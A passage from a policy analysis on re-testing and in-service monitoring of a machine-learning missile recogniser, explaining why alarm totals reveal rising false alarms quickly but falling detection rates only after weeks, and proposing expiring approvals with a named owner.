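When the enemy introduces a new missile, the recogniser's false-alarm results remain valid as long as the traffic is the same, because the recogniser has not changed. However, its measured miss rate does not cover the new type. The crew should know this immediately, even if engineers need months to build a realistic target. If the developer retrains the recogniser to find the new missile, the tester has to measure false alarms again as well as misses, because a network that learns to detect a missile resembling a business jet may start classifying business jets as missiles.

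Hegseth's counter-drone memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This is reasonable for identical copies in similar places. For a recogniser, reviewers should count a new enemy weapon as a material change, even if the recogniser's code is unchanged.

### What monitoring in service can detect

Directive 3000.09 also requires monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more tests. Monitoring is good at finding false alarms, because most aircraft eventually land and can then be identified, but it is poor at finding misses.

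In the invented example, the recogniser raises about 110 alarms a day. If the alarms are independent, the daily total typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the total rises to about 160, and the crew can see within a day or two that something is wrong.

If a new decoy or flight path cut the detection rate from 99% to 50%, the number of alarms would fall by only about five a day, which is well within the normal variation. Someone watching the alarm totals would need about 40 days to notice the fall with reasonable confidence, much longer than people near the targets would need. By then, the system would have failed to recognise about 200 missiles.

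A monitor can work better if it tracks the model's inputs as well as its outputs. If the measured altitudes, speeds or cross sections start to differ from those in the test data, the approval may no longer apply to the current conditions, even if every output so far has been correct. A second sensor can reveal some missed missiles if it does not fail on the same objects. Neither method would help identify a missile whose measurements from both sensors match those of an ordinary airliner.

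Richard and colleagues recommend that evidence expire under defined conditions and that the remaining uncertainty have a named owner. Their advice concerns AI agents, but it suits a recogniser too. An approval could lapse after 12 months, after any retraining, or when the daily alarm count stays outside an agreed range. The owner needs the authority to withdraw the recogniser from automatic firing while keeping it available for alerts, because an official who can only choose between full use and complete shutdown will hesitate to act on early signs of a problem.
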